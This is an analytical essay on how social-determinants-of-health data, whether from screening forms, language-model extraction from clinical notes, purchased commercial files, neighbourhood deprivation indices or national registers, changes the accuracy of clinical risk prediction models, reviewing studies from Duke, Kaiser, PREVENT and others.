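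If the clinic then starts asking everyone about housing, all 2,000 patients will have the code, and the model will predict 500 events among them when only 300 will occur. Better recording will have made the model less accurate until someone refits it. The same could happen when a model developed at a hospital that rarely asks about housing is used at one that always does.

*Look for Undocumented Social Determinants of Health in Patient Charts*, a trade article for hospital case managers, reports that patients were more likely to return to the emergency department if their charts had no information on whom they lived with. Staff may leave a field blank because the patient seems too healthy to need the question, but perhaps also because they are too rushed to ask or the patient is too ill or confused to answer. A model can learn what a blank means at one hospital, but there's no reason to expect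 it to mean the same at another.

### Asking patients directly

Clinics can use a questionnaire to collect the missing information, but the main weakness of this approach is that many patients never fill it in. *Registered Nurses' Perspectives on Documenting Social Determinants of Health* (2026) cites a finding that only 2% of patients at more than 100 US community health centres had a documented screening. A family practice in Toronto has offered an 11-item survey in its waiting rooms since 2013. The survey has reached about a third of patients, according to *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status* (2026).

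Even hospital patients' records can lack answers about social needs. STITCHES's *Missing social-needs screens leave surgeons blind to patient risk* (2026) summarises a study of 1,172 people who had major planned surgery at three hospitals. Answers were missing for 52% of them in at least one area of need, though the share who weren't screened at all may be lower. Nurses blamed poor communication between teams, workflow limits, and patients' mental state after the anaesthetic.

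In a large pool of US records, *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) found that every non-White group had less complete data than White patients. After adjustment for age and gender, 23% of White patients had an entry on financial strain, compared with 18% of Asian patients. Among patients with an entry, the share under financial strain ranged from 31% (Asian patients) to 44% (Hispanic patients). Roughly four patients in five had no entry, so their records don't show whether they were under financial strain.

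Even a completed form may be wrong. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026) lists reluctance to disclose sensitive needs among the barriers, along with time pressure and online portals that some patients can't use. In *Under Pressure and Underrecognized*, Nelson (2026) reviewed the work of the social workers and nurses who do most of the asking, and found that trust, stigma and privacy concerns affect the quality of the answers. For example, a mother may answer "no" to a question about running out of food if she thinks a "yes" could bring a visit from child protection.

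Hospitals then have to store the answers where other people will find them. *An examination of the availability and characteristics of social needs data* (Hatef, Kitchen and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at Johns Hopkins documented social needs inconsistently across parts of the record. A model that uses only one of those parts will miss answers that patients have already given.

### Language models that read the notes

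Researchers usually judge note-reading software by its recall, the share of real cases it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are correct. The F1 score combines the two.

Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models*, asked seven language models to assign eight social codes from ICD-9, an older version of the disease classification, to 139 admissions at a Boston hospital. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did best, with an F1 of 89.1% across all the codes pooled, but its results varied widely from code to code.

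| Social problem | Admissions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family alcoholism | 30 | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Homelessness | 97 | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Unemployment | 28 | 84.5% | 95.9% |
| Physical or sexual abuse | 14 | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Inadequate material resources | 8 | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| No family caregiver | 12 | 52.8% | 95.8% |
| Legal problems | 14 | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Emotional abuse | 4 | 25.0% | 100.0% |

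Homelessness makes up almost half of the cases, which raises the pooled score. If each code counts equally, the F1 score falls to 66.5%. The model was good at finding homeless people, but it missed almost half of those with no family to look after them. Some of these figures are based on very few patients, and only one person decided which answers were correct.

Part of the shortfall comes from the models' conservative instructions. The models could assign the code for inadequate resources only if a note explicitly recorded that the patient couldn't afford something, such as medication or food. They could never assign it to a homeless patient. Rules like these avoid false labels but miss patients whose notes only suggest money trouble.

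Khan and colleagues also scored the model against the codes that the hospital had originally assigned. The F1 dropped from 89.1% to 67.0% because the notes contained evidence of problems that nobody had coded. Guevara and colleagues had found the same gap on a larger scale in January 2024. Healthcare Dive's *Generative AI can identify social determinants of health data in notes* reports that their models identified 93.8% of patients with adverse social factors, while diagnosis codes identified 2%. Guevara's team also found that GPT-4 was more likely than their models to change its answer when they added the patient's race or gender to the text.

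*Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) reports that a model trained at Nantes University Hospital found at least one social factor in 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for codes. The 95.8% figure means less than it seems to, because the 13 categories include smoking, occupation and marital status, so a married non-smoker with a job would count. The model did well on those categories and on whether the patient lived alone, but less well on housing, income and education. Only 32,666 of 206,973 consultation and hospital reports (16%) had a social history section, so the team had to search for suitable text.

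Software can extract social information from health records only if someone wrote it down. *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 142 papers on extracting this information. Half covered housing, but only 3.5% covered immigration status. According to the review, researchers may avoid such topics partly because clinical notes mention them inconsistently or not at all. Immigrant status was also among the facts that Calgary's hospitals documented least.

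### The system at Zuckerberg San Francisco General

Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital, already uses this kind of extraction in patient care. Its system, described in *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026), searches coded data and notes for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need, then matches the patient with local services. Social workers review the assessment and the matches before any recommendation reaches the patient. The software can also help fill in about 20 different referral forms. The team is now developing a way to check whether the referrals led to any help.

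The case for the system is that the work takes a long time by hand. UCSF's *The Whole Person Care Navigator* (2025), a proposal by the same team to bring the tool to the university's own hospitals, estimates that social workers spend about 60 minutes per patient reading charts from several visits, and that they can't get to 25% of inpatients on the medical teams. According to the university's care management department, the existing structured screening may miss up to 85% of patients with a social or behavioural risk. The 85% figure is an internal estimate in a bid for support, so I would treat it with some caution.

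The prototype used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checked its own output and attached a direct quotation from the notes to each summary. A social worker can quickly see whether the quotation supports the summary, which is a good defence against invented facts. The quotations do not show what the model left out, so finding omissions would require someone to read a sample of charts in full.

Software also lacks local knowledge, such as which shelter has beds or which form a food bank requires. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025), which describes building language-model tools at a safety-net hospital, stresses that both the models and their developers tend to lack this knowledge. One reader of the UCSF proposal raised a more serious worry, that a summary could expose a patient's history of abuse to the wrong person. A note about a violent partner is safer deep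 in the record than at the top of a screen that the partner might see.

The proposal was for a randomised trial across the university's sites. The trial would measure both the time spent on charts and whether each treatment plan suited the patient's social needs.

### Buying the information

Health systems can also get social data without asking patients or reading their notes. *Integrating Social and Medical Care* (Gottlieb and Alderwick, 2019) described companies that had begun to sell data on people's banking history, vehicles, property, education and criminal records, linked to their health records. One of them, Carrot Health, advertised that 22% of people who owned a Cutlass Ciera, an old American saloon car, had diabetes, the third-highest rate among owners of any vehicle.

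The car is a proxy, with the same weaknesses as emergency visits in the invented clinic. Most Cutlass Ciera owners don't have diabetes, and a patient too poor to own any car isn't in the data. People without a bank account or property are probably missing too, so commercial files may contain the least information about those in the most trouble. Purchased data also take away patients' choice about what to disclose. Someone who decides not to tell the doctor about a criminal conviction may find that the hospital has bought the information anyway.

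Gottlieb and Alderwick were more worried about what hospitals would do with the predictions. Their example is a hospital that receives a fixed payment for each hip replacement and loses money if the patient has to come back. If the data show that owners of a certain car are often readmitted, the hospital could give them extra help before and after surgery, or it could discourage them from having the operation. Both policies use the same model with the same accuracy. Questionnaires and notes can lead to the same kind of exclusion, but the exclusion is harder to spot when the variable is a make of car.

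### Can the rest of the record reveal social need?

Defenders of purely clinical models argue that hardship leaves traces in diagnoses and visits. Holcomb, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Predicting health-related social needs in Medicaid and Medicare populations using machine learning*. They studied 9,800 publicly insured people in the Houston area who had answered a questionnaire about housing, food, transport and utility bills. Of these, 57% had at least one need. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from two years of diagnoses, procedures, demographics and insurance type, along with census data on the patient's neighbourhood.

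The AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.68, with the highest for predicting whether a patient had any need. Census data added little, except for predicting trouble with utility bills. Holcomb and colleagues concluded that the model could help decide whom to screen first, but that screening only the people it flagged would miss many patients.

By a rough calculation, if a model has an AUC of 0.68, screening the higher-scoring half of patients would find about 61% of those with a need, compared with 50% from screening a random half. This assumes that the scores of people with and without a need follow bell curves of the same width. At that rate, this approach would have missed about 2,200 of the 5,588 people in Houston who reported a need.

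The model's true performance may be worse. Holcomb and colleagues excluded 2,814 survey records because the address on the survey was more than a kilometre from the one in the health record, and another 2,418 because they had no matching health record. People who have just moved, or who rarely see a doctor, are probably among the hardest to predict and the most likely to need help. But the model had no laboratory results or notes, so a model using fuller records might do better.

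A record that predicts need this poorly is far from a perfect proxy for it. The results don't rule out mediation, though, because poverty can do some of its harm by raising blood pressure, even if a patient's blood pressure can't be used to tell whether they are poor.

The later Johns Hopkins study had far more data, but its predictions were only slightly more accurate. Hatef, Chang and colleagues used one year's records to predict whether a patient would have a documented social need the next year. They had 1.85 million observations from four yearly cohorts. The AUC was 0.70 overall, 0.71 in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 0.67 in the least disadvantaged.

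Their outcome was also easier to predict than Houston's, because it was an entry in the record rather than the patient's own answer. The strongest predictor was a need documented the year before, which more than tripled the odds, followed by an emergency department visit. Both could reflect hardship, but also contact with staff who record needs. A patient in serious difficulty who seldom sees a doctor would get a low score, and because nobody would document the need, that score would count as correct.

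## Studies that add neighbourhood data to the record

A health record nearly always contains the patient's address, even if it doesn't show whether the patient can pay the rent. Researchers can match that address to census data and add the local poverty rate or average income to the patient's file. Because they can do this for a million people without surveying anyone, many studies of what social information adds to a prediction model have used area-level measures.

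Researchers usually fit a model on clinical data alone, then fit it again on the same patients with the neighbourhood measure added. They compare how well the two versions rank patients who weren't used in the fitting, because even random numbers could seem to improve a model tested on the patients it was fitted to.

How much a neighbourhood measure improves prediction depends as much on the original model as on the measure itself. If the model contains only age and sex, the improvement includes the effects of poverty on blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. If it already contains hundreds of diagnoses, the measure can add only information that those diagnoses don't provide.

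### How a deprivation index is built

The Social Deprivation Index, the optional input in the PREVENT heart-risk equations, combines seven census figures for an area. *Social Determinants of Health and Clinical Outcomes in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) lists them as the percentages of people in poverty, people with fewer than 12 years of education, people in rented homes, people in overcrowded homes, single-parent households, households without a car, and adults under 65 without a job. The score runs from 0 to 100. The Area Deprivation Index, another common choice, uses 17 census indicators, according to *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* (2023).

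Principal component analysis is a common way to decide how much each indicator counts in a neighbourhood deprivation index. It finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation the indicators share, so indicators that rise and fall with the others get larger weights. *Neighborhood deprivation and oncotype DX recurrence scores among Black and White women* (2026) applied it to eight indicators for every small census area in Georgia, added up the weighted values and divided the areas into quarters. Because the weights are not tuned to predict illness, an index can summarise disadvantage well and still predict stroke poorly.

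Neighbourhood data can misdescribe the people who live in an area. *Assessing area level deprivation as a proxy for individual level social risks* (2023) found that area measures agreed with individuals' own social risks for 53–77% of people. Sensitivity never exceeded 42%, so the area measures missed at least 58% of the people who had any given problem. Most poor people live outside the poorest areas, and many people in those areas are not poor.

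In the invented clinic from the earlier sections, 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have unstable housing and a 15% risk, and the rest have a 5% risk. Suppose 2,500 patients live in deprived areas, 800 of them with unstable housing and 1,700 with stable housing. The area measure then has a sensitivity of 40% and agrees with patients' true housing status 71% of the time, which is within the range that real indices achieve.

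Patients in the deprived areas will have 800 × 15% + 1,700 × 5% = 205 events, a risk of 8.2%. The other 7,500 patients will have 495 events, a risk of 6.6%. The risk ratio is about 1.2, compared with 3 for housing itself, and the AUC is 0.52, compared with 0.62. Nobody reaches the clinic's 10% treatment threshold, so the net benefit is zero. Housing is the only factor that affects risk in this clinic, but a researcher who had only the area measure might conclude that it hardly matters.

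Area measures also capture things that individual measures miss, such as the air, shops and bus routes that everyone in a neighbourhood shares. The Census Bureau (2026) linked health records to its own data and compared eight area measures across four health outcomes. In some cases, patients in the most deprived areas were more than twice as likely as those in the least deprived to have high blood pressure, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. The area was often a better indicator of a patient's chance of chronic illness than the patient's own socioeconomic background. The study looked at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the areas made people ill.

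### The Duke study

*Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes* (Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first broad tests. The researchers combined records from the Duke University Health System, which provides primary care to about 85% of residents of Durham County, North Carolina, with records from a health centre that mainly treats underserved patients. They scored each of the county's 73 census tracts on a seven-part index covering crowding, house values, unemployment, poverty, income and two levels of education.

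The clinical model had 41 predictors, including demographics, diagnoses, laboratory tests, medicines and past visits. Bhavsar and colleagues used a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees and can detect thresholds and interactions that a simple weighted sum would miss. They trained it on 90,097 patients from the start of 2009 and tested it on 122,812 from the start of 2012, with up to three years of follow-up for each group. Because both groups came from the same county, they probably share many patients, which makes this a weaker test than one on a new population.

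People in poorer neighbourhoods reached seven of the eight outcomes sooner. The exception was the next outpatient visit, which came sooner for people in better-off areas. But adding the neighbourhood score barely changed the C-statistics (the equivalent of the AUC for predicting the time until an event).

| Outcome | Neighbourhood alone | Record alone | Record and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
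| Heart attack | 0.525 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Stroke | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Asthma admission | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Accident admission | 0.606 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Emergency visit | 0.629 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Inpatient stay | 0.532 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| Outpatient visit | 0.507 | 0.674 | 0.677 |
| Influenza admission | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.565 |

For stroke, the neighbourhood score alone ranked patients no better than chance, so it could add almost nothing. The differences between rich and poor areas were still statistically significant, but with this many patients even a slight difference will be. The three largest gains were for accidents, emergency visits and asthma, the only outcomes for which the neighbourhood score alone exceeded 0.6.

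A neighbourhood score can be redundant in a model that already counts past emergency visits, because those visits contain much of the same information about future ones. In the year before the training period, patients in the poorest quarter of areas averaged 0.97 emergency visits, while those in the best-off quarter averaged 0.16.

Bhavsar and colleagues measured how well the record could predict the neighbourhood score. All the clinical predictors together explained 31.2% of the score's variation, and they thought this overlap was probably the main reason that adding the score did not improve predictions. But age, sex, race and insurance alone explained 28.7%, so all the diagnoses, tests, medicines and visits added only 2.5 percentage points. The record was a partial proxy for the neighbourhood mostly because it listed the patient's race and insurer, and many newer models, including PREVENT,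 omit race by design. The record also left more than two thirds of the score's variation unexplained, so the score must have failed to improve predictions largely because this remaining variation had little to do with who fell ill.

Adding the neighbourhood index did not improve predictions over any period the team tested, from 30 days to three years. Results were similar when they replaced the index with components drawn from the full range of census variables. They had expected neighbourhood data to help more with predictions over longer periods, because hardship takes time to damage health.

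### Three million patients in California

Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, also added neighbourhood data to the record, for 2,951,588 adults at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an insurer and hospital system. They used 27 neighbourhood variables, including a deprivation index and measures of transport, housing, jobs, access to food, crime, the environment and walkability. The models predicted whether a patient would die in the next year, and whether they would be above the 80th percentile for cost and for each of five kinds of visit or hospital stay.

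The baseline model used 123 administrative variables, including 117 diagnosis groups and a score that predicts future cost. Its AUC with a neural network, the best of three methods, ranged from 0.73 for emergency visits to 0.94 for death. Adding the 27 neighbourhood variables left six of the seven AUCs the same to two decimal places and lowered the one for cost from 0.85 to 0.84. Adding them did not improve the results of the other two methods either.

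In the same experiment, Schuler and colleagues tried adding 18 clinical variables, including blood sugar, body mass index and a severity score based on 14 laboratory tests. Only the AUC for unplanned hospital stays changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.86. The baseline already included so many diagnoses that any new variable, social or medical, had little left to explain, so this result does not mean that blood tests are irrelevant to health.

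Schuler and colleagues argue that if the neighbourhood data helped any subgroup, the overall results would have improved slightly, so any group that benefits may be too small to detect. This is reasonable only for large groups. If a group accounts for 4% of the deaths, and the new data add 0.05 to the chance of ranking each of those deaths correctly, the overall AUC rises by 0.002. Rounding would hide that rise, although the improvement could matter a good deal to the people in the group.

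### Intensive care and a community clinic

In a 2023 study, Yang and colleagues added nearly 1,600 area-level variables from three public sources to MIMIC-IV, a public database with more than 70,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. These variables did not improve predictions of death or readmission across all patients, but they found that the variables could make the models fairer and better calibrated in some subgroups. How much the variables helped depended on the group and the outcome.

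The area data were very coarse. The team matched patients to counties to protect their identities, although elsewhere the paper describes two of the three sources as census-tract data. One source provided only 56 distinct sets of values for the whole database. A Boston county includes both mansions and homeless shelters, so its average is unlikely to help predict which patient survives. Yang and colleagues also note that area data may vary too little within a single region to be informative.

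The area variables did not correlate strongly with patients' laboratory results, risk scores or other illnesses, so this hospital's records were not standing in for neighbourhood data. More likely, county statistics have little bearing on whether someone who is already critically ill survives.

Neighbourhood data improved predictions more when the outcome was itself social. *Choice of measurement approach for area-level social determinants of health* (2022) compares six ways of adding area data to models that predict two events after a primary care visit, a referral to a social worker and a hospital admission. The study used 209,605 patient encounters at a community health centre in Indianapolis. The area data improved the prediction of referrals. The gain was largest when the researchers entered each measure separately instead of first combining them into an index, perhaps because the model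 could then give most weight to the measures that mattered for referrals. An index uses the same preset weights for every outcome.

The Indianapolis result seems to conflict with the Houston study in the previous section, where census data added little to predictions of the needs patients reported. But referrals depend on clinicians' judgement as well as patients' needs, and clinicians may be more likely to consider a social worker for patients from poor neighbourhoods.

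### A gain for Black patients only

Matthew Segar, Ambarish Pandey and colleagues found a larger effect in 2022, but only for Black patients. The Hospitalist reports that they trained machine-learning models on 123,634 people hospitalised with heart failure to predict who would die in hospital. The models for Black patients and for everyone else both ranked patients' risk better than the heart-failure registry's existing score, which had an AUC of 0.69. Adding ZIP code data, such as income, unemployment and education, improved predictions for Black patients but not for the rest.

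Five of the 20 most important predictors for Black patients were ZIP-code variables. Together they accounted for 11.6% of the risk of death that the researchers attributed to particular factors in that population. For the other patients, the only ZIP-code variable in the top 20 was the share of residents over 65, which accounted for 0.5%. That variable was also among the five for Black patients, so not all of the 11.6% reflects hardship.

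The result suggests that social conditions still matter considerably once a patient is acutely ill. One possible explanation is segregation. If Black patients live among people whose circumstances resemble their own, a ZIP code is a better guide to their circumstances than to those of other patients. The ZIP code may also reflect the quality of the hospital that treated them. These explanations have different remedies, and we can't tell from the improvement in prediction which is right.

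It also shows the weakness of Schuler and colleagues' reasoning about subgroups. A team that ran only one comparison on everyone could easily have seen a small average gain and dismissed it.

### PREVENT and its optional index

The PREVENT equations are the most prominent clinical tool that includes a neighbourhood measure. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) develops them from the records of 3.28 million US adults in 25 datasets and tests them on another 3.33 million people in 21 datasets. In the test datasets, the median C-statistic for cardiovascular disease was 0.794 for the women's equations and 0.757 for the men's.

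The base version of the American Heart Association's PREVENT calculator uses no social data. Doctors can add up to three optional items: urine protein level, haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and the Social Deprivation Index for the patient's ZIP code. The calculator still gives an estimate without them, according to the association's *PREVENT FAQs*.

Adding all three together raised the C-statistic by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. In their commentary *PREVENT Equations*, Razavi, Kohli and colleagues (2024) report that none of the three added more than 0.004, so the index adds between 0 and 0.004. For comparison, they cite a gain of 0.09 from adding a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries to the older equations that PREVENT was designed to replace.

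The 0.004 and 0.005 include the effect of the two laboratory tests, so they don't measure the effect of social information alone. Both tests can change a person's predicted risk far more than the index does. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that, for an otherwise average 50-year-old woman, the ten-year risk rises from 0.9% to 4.0% across the full range of urine protein. The difference between the least and most deprived areas is 0.4 percentage points, slightly less than the change from 1.6% to 2.2% across the range of total cholesterol, one of the standard inputs. For a man of the same age, the index moves the risk from 2.5% to 3.3%.

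A few features of the data may have made the optional items look less useful than they are. Razavi and colleagues note that about four in five people without diabetes had no haemoglobin A1c result, which could have reduced the gain from that test. The developers built the version with the deprivation index on a smaller subset, and about 80% of all participants were White, as *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* points out. Average follow-up was only 4.8 years, so the developers had to extrapolate to predict ten-year risk. Their data would also mostly miss any harm from hardship that takes more than five years to appear.

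An American Heart Association statement led by Khan (2023) explains that the PREVENT equations leave out diet and exercise because these affect the heart mostly through conditions the equations already include, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The same argument would apply to poverty, to the extent that it acts through those conditions.

According to the statement, body mass index also adds very little to the ranking of patients by their risk of a heart attack or stroke, for the same reason, but a model that leaves it out may be badly calibrated for heavier people. In a study of 37,311 people, the older equations, which did not include body mass index, predicted 1.36 times the observed risk among those with moderate or severe obesity. Whether PREVENT is well calibrated for poor patients is therefore a separate question, covered in a later section.

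### A new test in 2026

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, re-estimated the PREVENT equations once with social predictors and once without. They used the records of 554,675 adults aged 30–79 who did not yet have cardiovascular disease. The data came from Truveta, a company that pools records from many US health systems. Over ten years, 1.8% of the patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event caused by clogged arteries.

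The social predictors had minimal impact on discrimination or calibration. In every subgroup, the changes were mostly small and included both improvements and declines, as one would expect if they were largely due to chance. Duke AI Health's *Debiasing Clinical Care Algorithms*, a summary of the same project, is slightly more positive, reporting "modest performance gains" from adding social variables and adapting the model to local data.

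The study by Wang and colleagues probably doesn't belong with the other neighbourhood studies, because its social predictors were most likely individual-level. Wang and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether the predictors described patients or places. However, Truveta (2023) advertises "per-patient" data on education, income, housing stability and social support, and offers several hundred further items through LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data broker. Wang and colleagues also compared patients with and without a college education, and those with public and private insurance, which suggests that they had data about individuals.

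If so, the finding is a bigger problem for advocates of social data than another weak result from postcodes would be, because they can't blame it on the crudeness of neighbourhood averages. But these data probably came from commercial files rather than patients' own answers, so they may be least complete for the poorest patients. The value of social data also depends on the outcome being predicted. In the Duke study, the neighbourhood score added nothing to the prediction of heart attacks, which clinical data already predicted very well. A weak result for heart disease is little evidence of how much social data would help predict emergency visits or readmissions.

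### Why the reviews were more favourable

These findings may surprise people who have read only the literature reviews. In *Social Determinants in Machine Learning Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models*, Zhao, Wood and colleagues (2021) searched five databases in 2020 and found 48 studies of machine-learning models that used social factors to predict cardiovascular disease. According to their abstract, most studies comparing models with and without social factors found that including them improved performance.

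But only three of the 48 made that comparison. In two of them, the improvement came from adding gender and race, which the review counts as social determinants. Neither measures housing, income or family support, and most clinical models already include sex. The review describes all three as showing an improvement, but also reports that the third, a model that used air quality to forecast demand for stroke care, got worse. On that reading, none of the three shows that adding data on income or housing improves predictions of heart disease.

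The studies were also small compared with the Duke and Kaiser studies. Half had 2,510 participants or fewer, and only five tested their model on patients from another hospital or population, so overfitting may have inflated some of the results.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because neighbourhood data improves a weak model more than a strong one. Bhavsar and colleagues cite earlier research in which neighbourhood status made the Framingham risk score more accurate. The Framingham score is an older heart-disease formula with only a few risk factors, whereas the Duke model had 41 predictors, so both findings can be correct. A postcode may help a clinic that knows a patient's age, cholesterol and blood pressure but has no history of their visits, while adding almost nothing for a hospital that has treated them for a decade.

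Publication bias may also make social factors look more useful than they are. A team that adds income to its model and sees no improvement can drop it and publish the clinical model, and a reviewer searching for models with social factors will never find that attempt. The Duke and Kaiser studies avoid this problem because both set out to test the value of neighbourhood data and published negative results, but there is no way to count the teams that didn't report theirs.

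The studies also predict different outcomes. In their survey of earlier research, Yang and colleagues found that most studies with community-level data reported no improvement in prediction. Studies with data on individual patients generally did report an improvement, but often for a specific outcome in a specific group, such as the risk of HIV or of attempted suicide. Averaging these results with those for heart attacks would give a misleading estimate of the value of social data.

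### Missing patients and missing illness

Researchers need an address to link someone to a neighbourhood. Schuler and colleagues removed patients who lacked neighbourhood data or Kaiser membership, and Bhavsar and colleagues included only people with a Durham County address and at least one visit in the previous year. A man who sleeps in his car may have no address on file, or he may have given his sister's, and the model then assigns him her neighbourhood. The studies also miss people who have lost their insurance or stopped seeing doctors. Social facts could matter most for these patients, so the studies probably underestimate the loss of accuracy from leaving those facts out, though nobody can tell from them by how much.

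Many of the outcomes also measure use of care rather than illness. In Durham, people in better-off areas had their next outpatient appointment sooner, even though people in poorer areas had more illnesses and took more medicines. If a woman needs an appointment but can't get time off work, her record has no visit, and a model that predicted none is scored as correct. Adding her neighbourhood might make the model better at predicting that she won't come. A health system that used such predictions to decide who needs care would send less of it to her area. Deaths are much less likely to go unrecorded, so Kaiser's result for mortality is more convincing than its results for cost and visits.

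None of the studies followed patients long enough to rule out a slower effect. Kaiser's predictions covered one year and Duke's at most three. Schuler and colleagues think neighbourhood data may be more useful over longer periods, and cite a study in which such data improved predictions of long-term survival after a heart attack. They also acknowledge that other researchers have found health to be more strongly linked to a patient's own socioeconomic status than to the neighbourhood's.

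## Studies that add facts about the individual patient

Schuler and colleagues found that adding 27 neighbourhood variables did not improve prediction in almost three million people. Social conditions may add little once a model includes a patient's diagnoses, or neighbourhood averages may describe individual residents poorly. In the invented clinic, an area measure hid most of the effect of housing. If poor measurement explains the weak results, models should improve when researchers replace the neighbourhood average with a fact about the patient.

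### Education by postcode and by questionnaire

Takkavatakarn, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tried that replacement in *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization*. They studied 20,805 patients who had stated their education in a questionnaire. They also estimated each patient's education from census data on people of the same gender and race or ethnicity in the same ZIP code. The two measures agreed for only 47% of patients.

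The team then predicted which of 13,715 patients would go into hospital for cardiovascular disease within five years. A model with age, gender, race or ethnicity and a summary score for other illnesses had an AUC of 0.71. Adding education by ZIP code raised it only to 0.72, while adding the patient's own answer about education raised it to 0.77.

A gain of 0.06 is very large for one question with four possible answers, and it would probably have been smaller with a better clinical model. The base model had no blood pressure readings or history of earlier admissions. Takkavatakarn and colleagues also trained software to guess each patient's education from area data and the health record, including illnesses and use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. The guesses matched the questionnaire for 67% of patients, and adding them to the model gave an AUC of 0.75. Guesses made from existing data can't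 add new facts about a patient, so much of this gain probably came from information that the base model didn't use.

The study may also have overstated how well education predicts hospital admission. It counted only admissions to Mount Sinai's own hospitals, and a patient's education may partly predict which hospital they choose.

Takkavatakarn and colleagues cite a systematic review by Chen, Tan and Padman (2020) that supports the same conclusion. All of its studies that used individual-level social data reported a significant improvement in prediction, compared with one of the six that added neighbourhood data to health records. The difference is too large to dismiss, though publication bias could explain some of it.

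### What high-risk veterans reported

The US Veterans Affairs health system, which treats former members of the armed forces, has tested a much longer questionnaire. Zulman, Maciejewski and colleagues posted it, with a two-dollar bill, to 10,000 patients whose risk of hospital admission or death was in the top quarter by the system's own score, and 4,685 (47%) replied (*Patient-Reported Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health and Estimated Risk of Hospitalization*, 2020).

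The researchers fitted one model with data from the health record and another that could also use about 25 survey measures. The C-statistic rose from 0.643 to 0.671 for admission within 90 days and from 0.636 to 0.651 for admission within 180 days.

Eight survey measures earned a place in the 90-day model:

- whether the patient was married or living with a partner
- insecure access to medicines
- confidence in filling in medical forms
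- smoking
- symptoms of depression
- self-rated health
- resilience, or the ability to recover from setbacks
- the belief that powerful others, such as doctors, control one's health

Only the first two are plainly social. A clinic could record smoking and depression without asking about a patient's home or income, and many already do. The questionnaire also covered food, transport, money, education, work, loneliness and social support, but none of these entered the final model for either period. They may still be relevant to health, because the selection procedure drops a variable if others already carry its information. But the study is weak evidence for adding the usual social-needs questions to a risk model.

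Some of the associations are unlikely to be causal. Patients with insecure access to medicines had 0.63 times the odds of admission, and those who rated their health as good or better had 1.36 times the odds of those who rated it fair or poor. Low resilience was associated with more admissions over 90 days but fewer over 180. Only about 260 patients were admitted within 90 days, and there were 25 candidate measures, so a few of the associations may well be due to chance. Having a partner was the most consistent predictor, with odds of admission about 30% lower over 90 days and 25% lower over 180.

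Zulman and colleagues had too few admissions to set some patients aside for testing, so they calculated both C-statistics on the same patients they used to build the models. Their main measure of fit, which penalises extra variables, improved substantially, but it doesn't replace testing on new patients. The record-only model also left out earlier admissions and the health system's own risk score. The study therefore doesn't show whether the survey would improve on the score that Veterans Affairs clinics already have.

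If the gain is real, it would be of some use to a programme that telephones patients. If staff called the highest-risk fifth of the 4,685 people, they would make 937 calls. A rough calculation, which assumes bell-shaped scores, suggests that they would reach 94 of the about 260 people who will soon go into hospital if they used the record-only model, and 104 if they used the model with survey answers. The programme would have to get survey answers from all 4,685 people to find the extra ten.

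Clinical use would also require these facts about patients who don't answer the survey. Within 180 days, 5.3% of patients who didn't reply had died, compared with 1.9% of those who did. Patients without a valid postal address never received the survey, so the study provides very little evidence about homeless veterans.

### Registers that need no answers

Researchers in the Netherlands can avoid this problem because the national registers hold income, benefits and household details for every legal resident. Muizelaar (2026), in *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health in Cardiovascular Disease*, linked these registers to the records of general practices and hospitals around Leiden and The Hague. The study covered 48,687 people aged 30 or over who had a warning sign such as obesity, raised blood pressure or high cholesterol, but no diabetes or cardiovascular disease.

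The model predicted who would develop either disease within five years. It used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Muizelaar trained it on data from 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age and the warning sign | 0.659 |
| Social data | 0.691 |
| Biomedical data | 0.728 |
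| Biomedical and social data | 0.738 |

The social data predicted fairly well alone but raised the AUC by only 0.010 when added to the biomedical data. The gain was statistically significant, and ten social variables with ten biomedical ones were enough to achieve it. It was still small, though, given that ordinary modelling choices produced half as much. The AUC rose by 0.005 when Muizelaar dropped two overlapping income variables and recorded age more precisely.

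The gain from social data may be even smaller than 0.010 when the clinical record is good. The practices had no usable data on smoking, diet or exercise. About half of the entries included a cholesterol result, but only 28% included a body mass index and 3% a measure of long-term blood sugar. If smoking is more common among people who receive housing benefit, data on the benefit will help the model partly by indicating who is likely to smoke. A practice that recorded smoking properly might then gain less from the register. But many practices have equally incomplete records, and a register could be a cheap way to fill the gaps.

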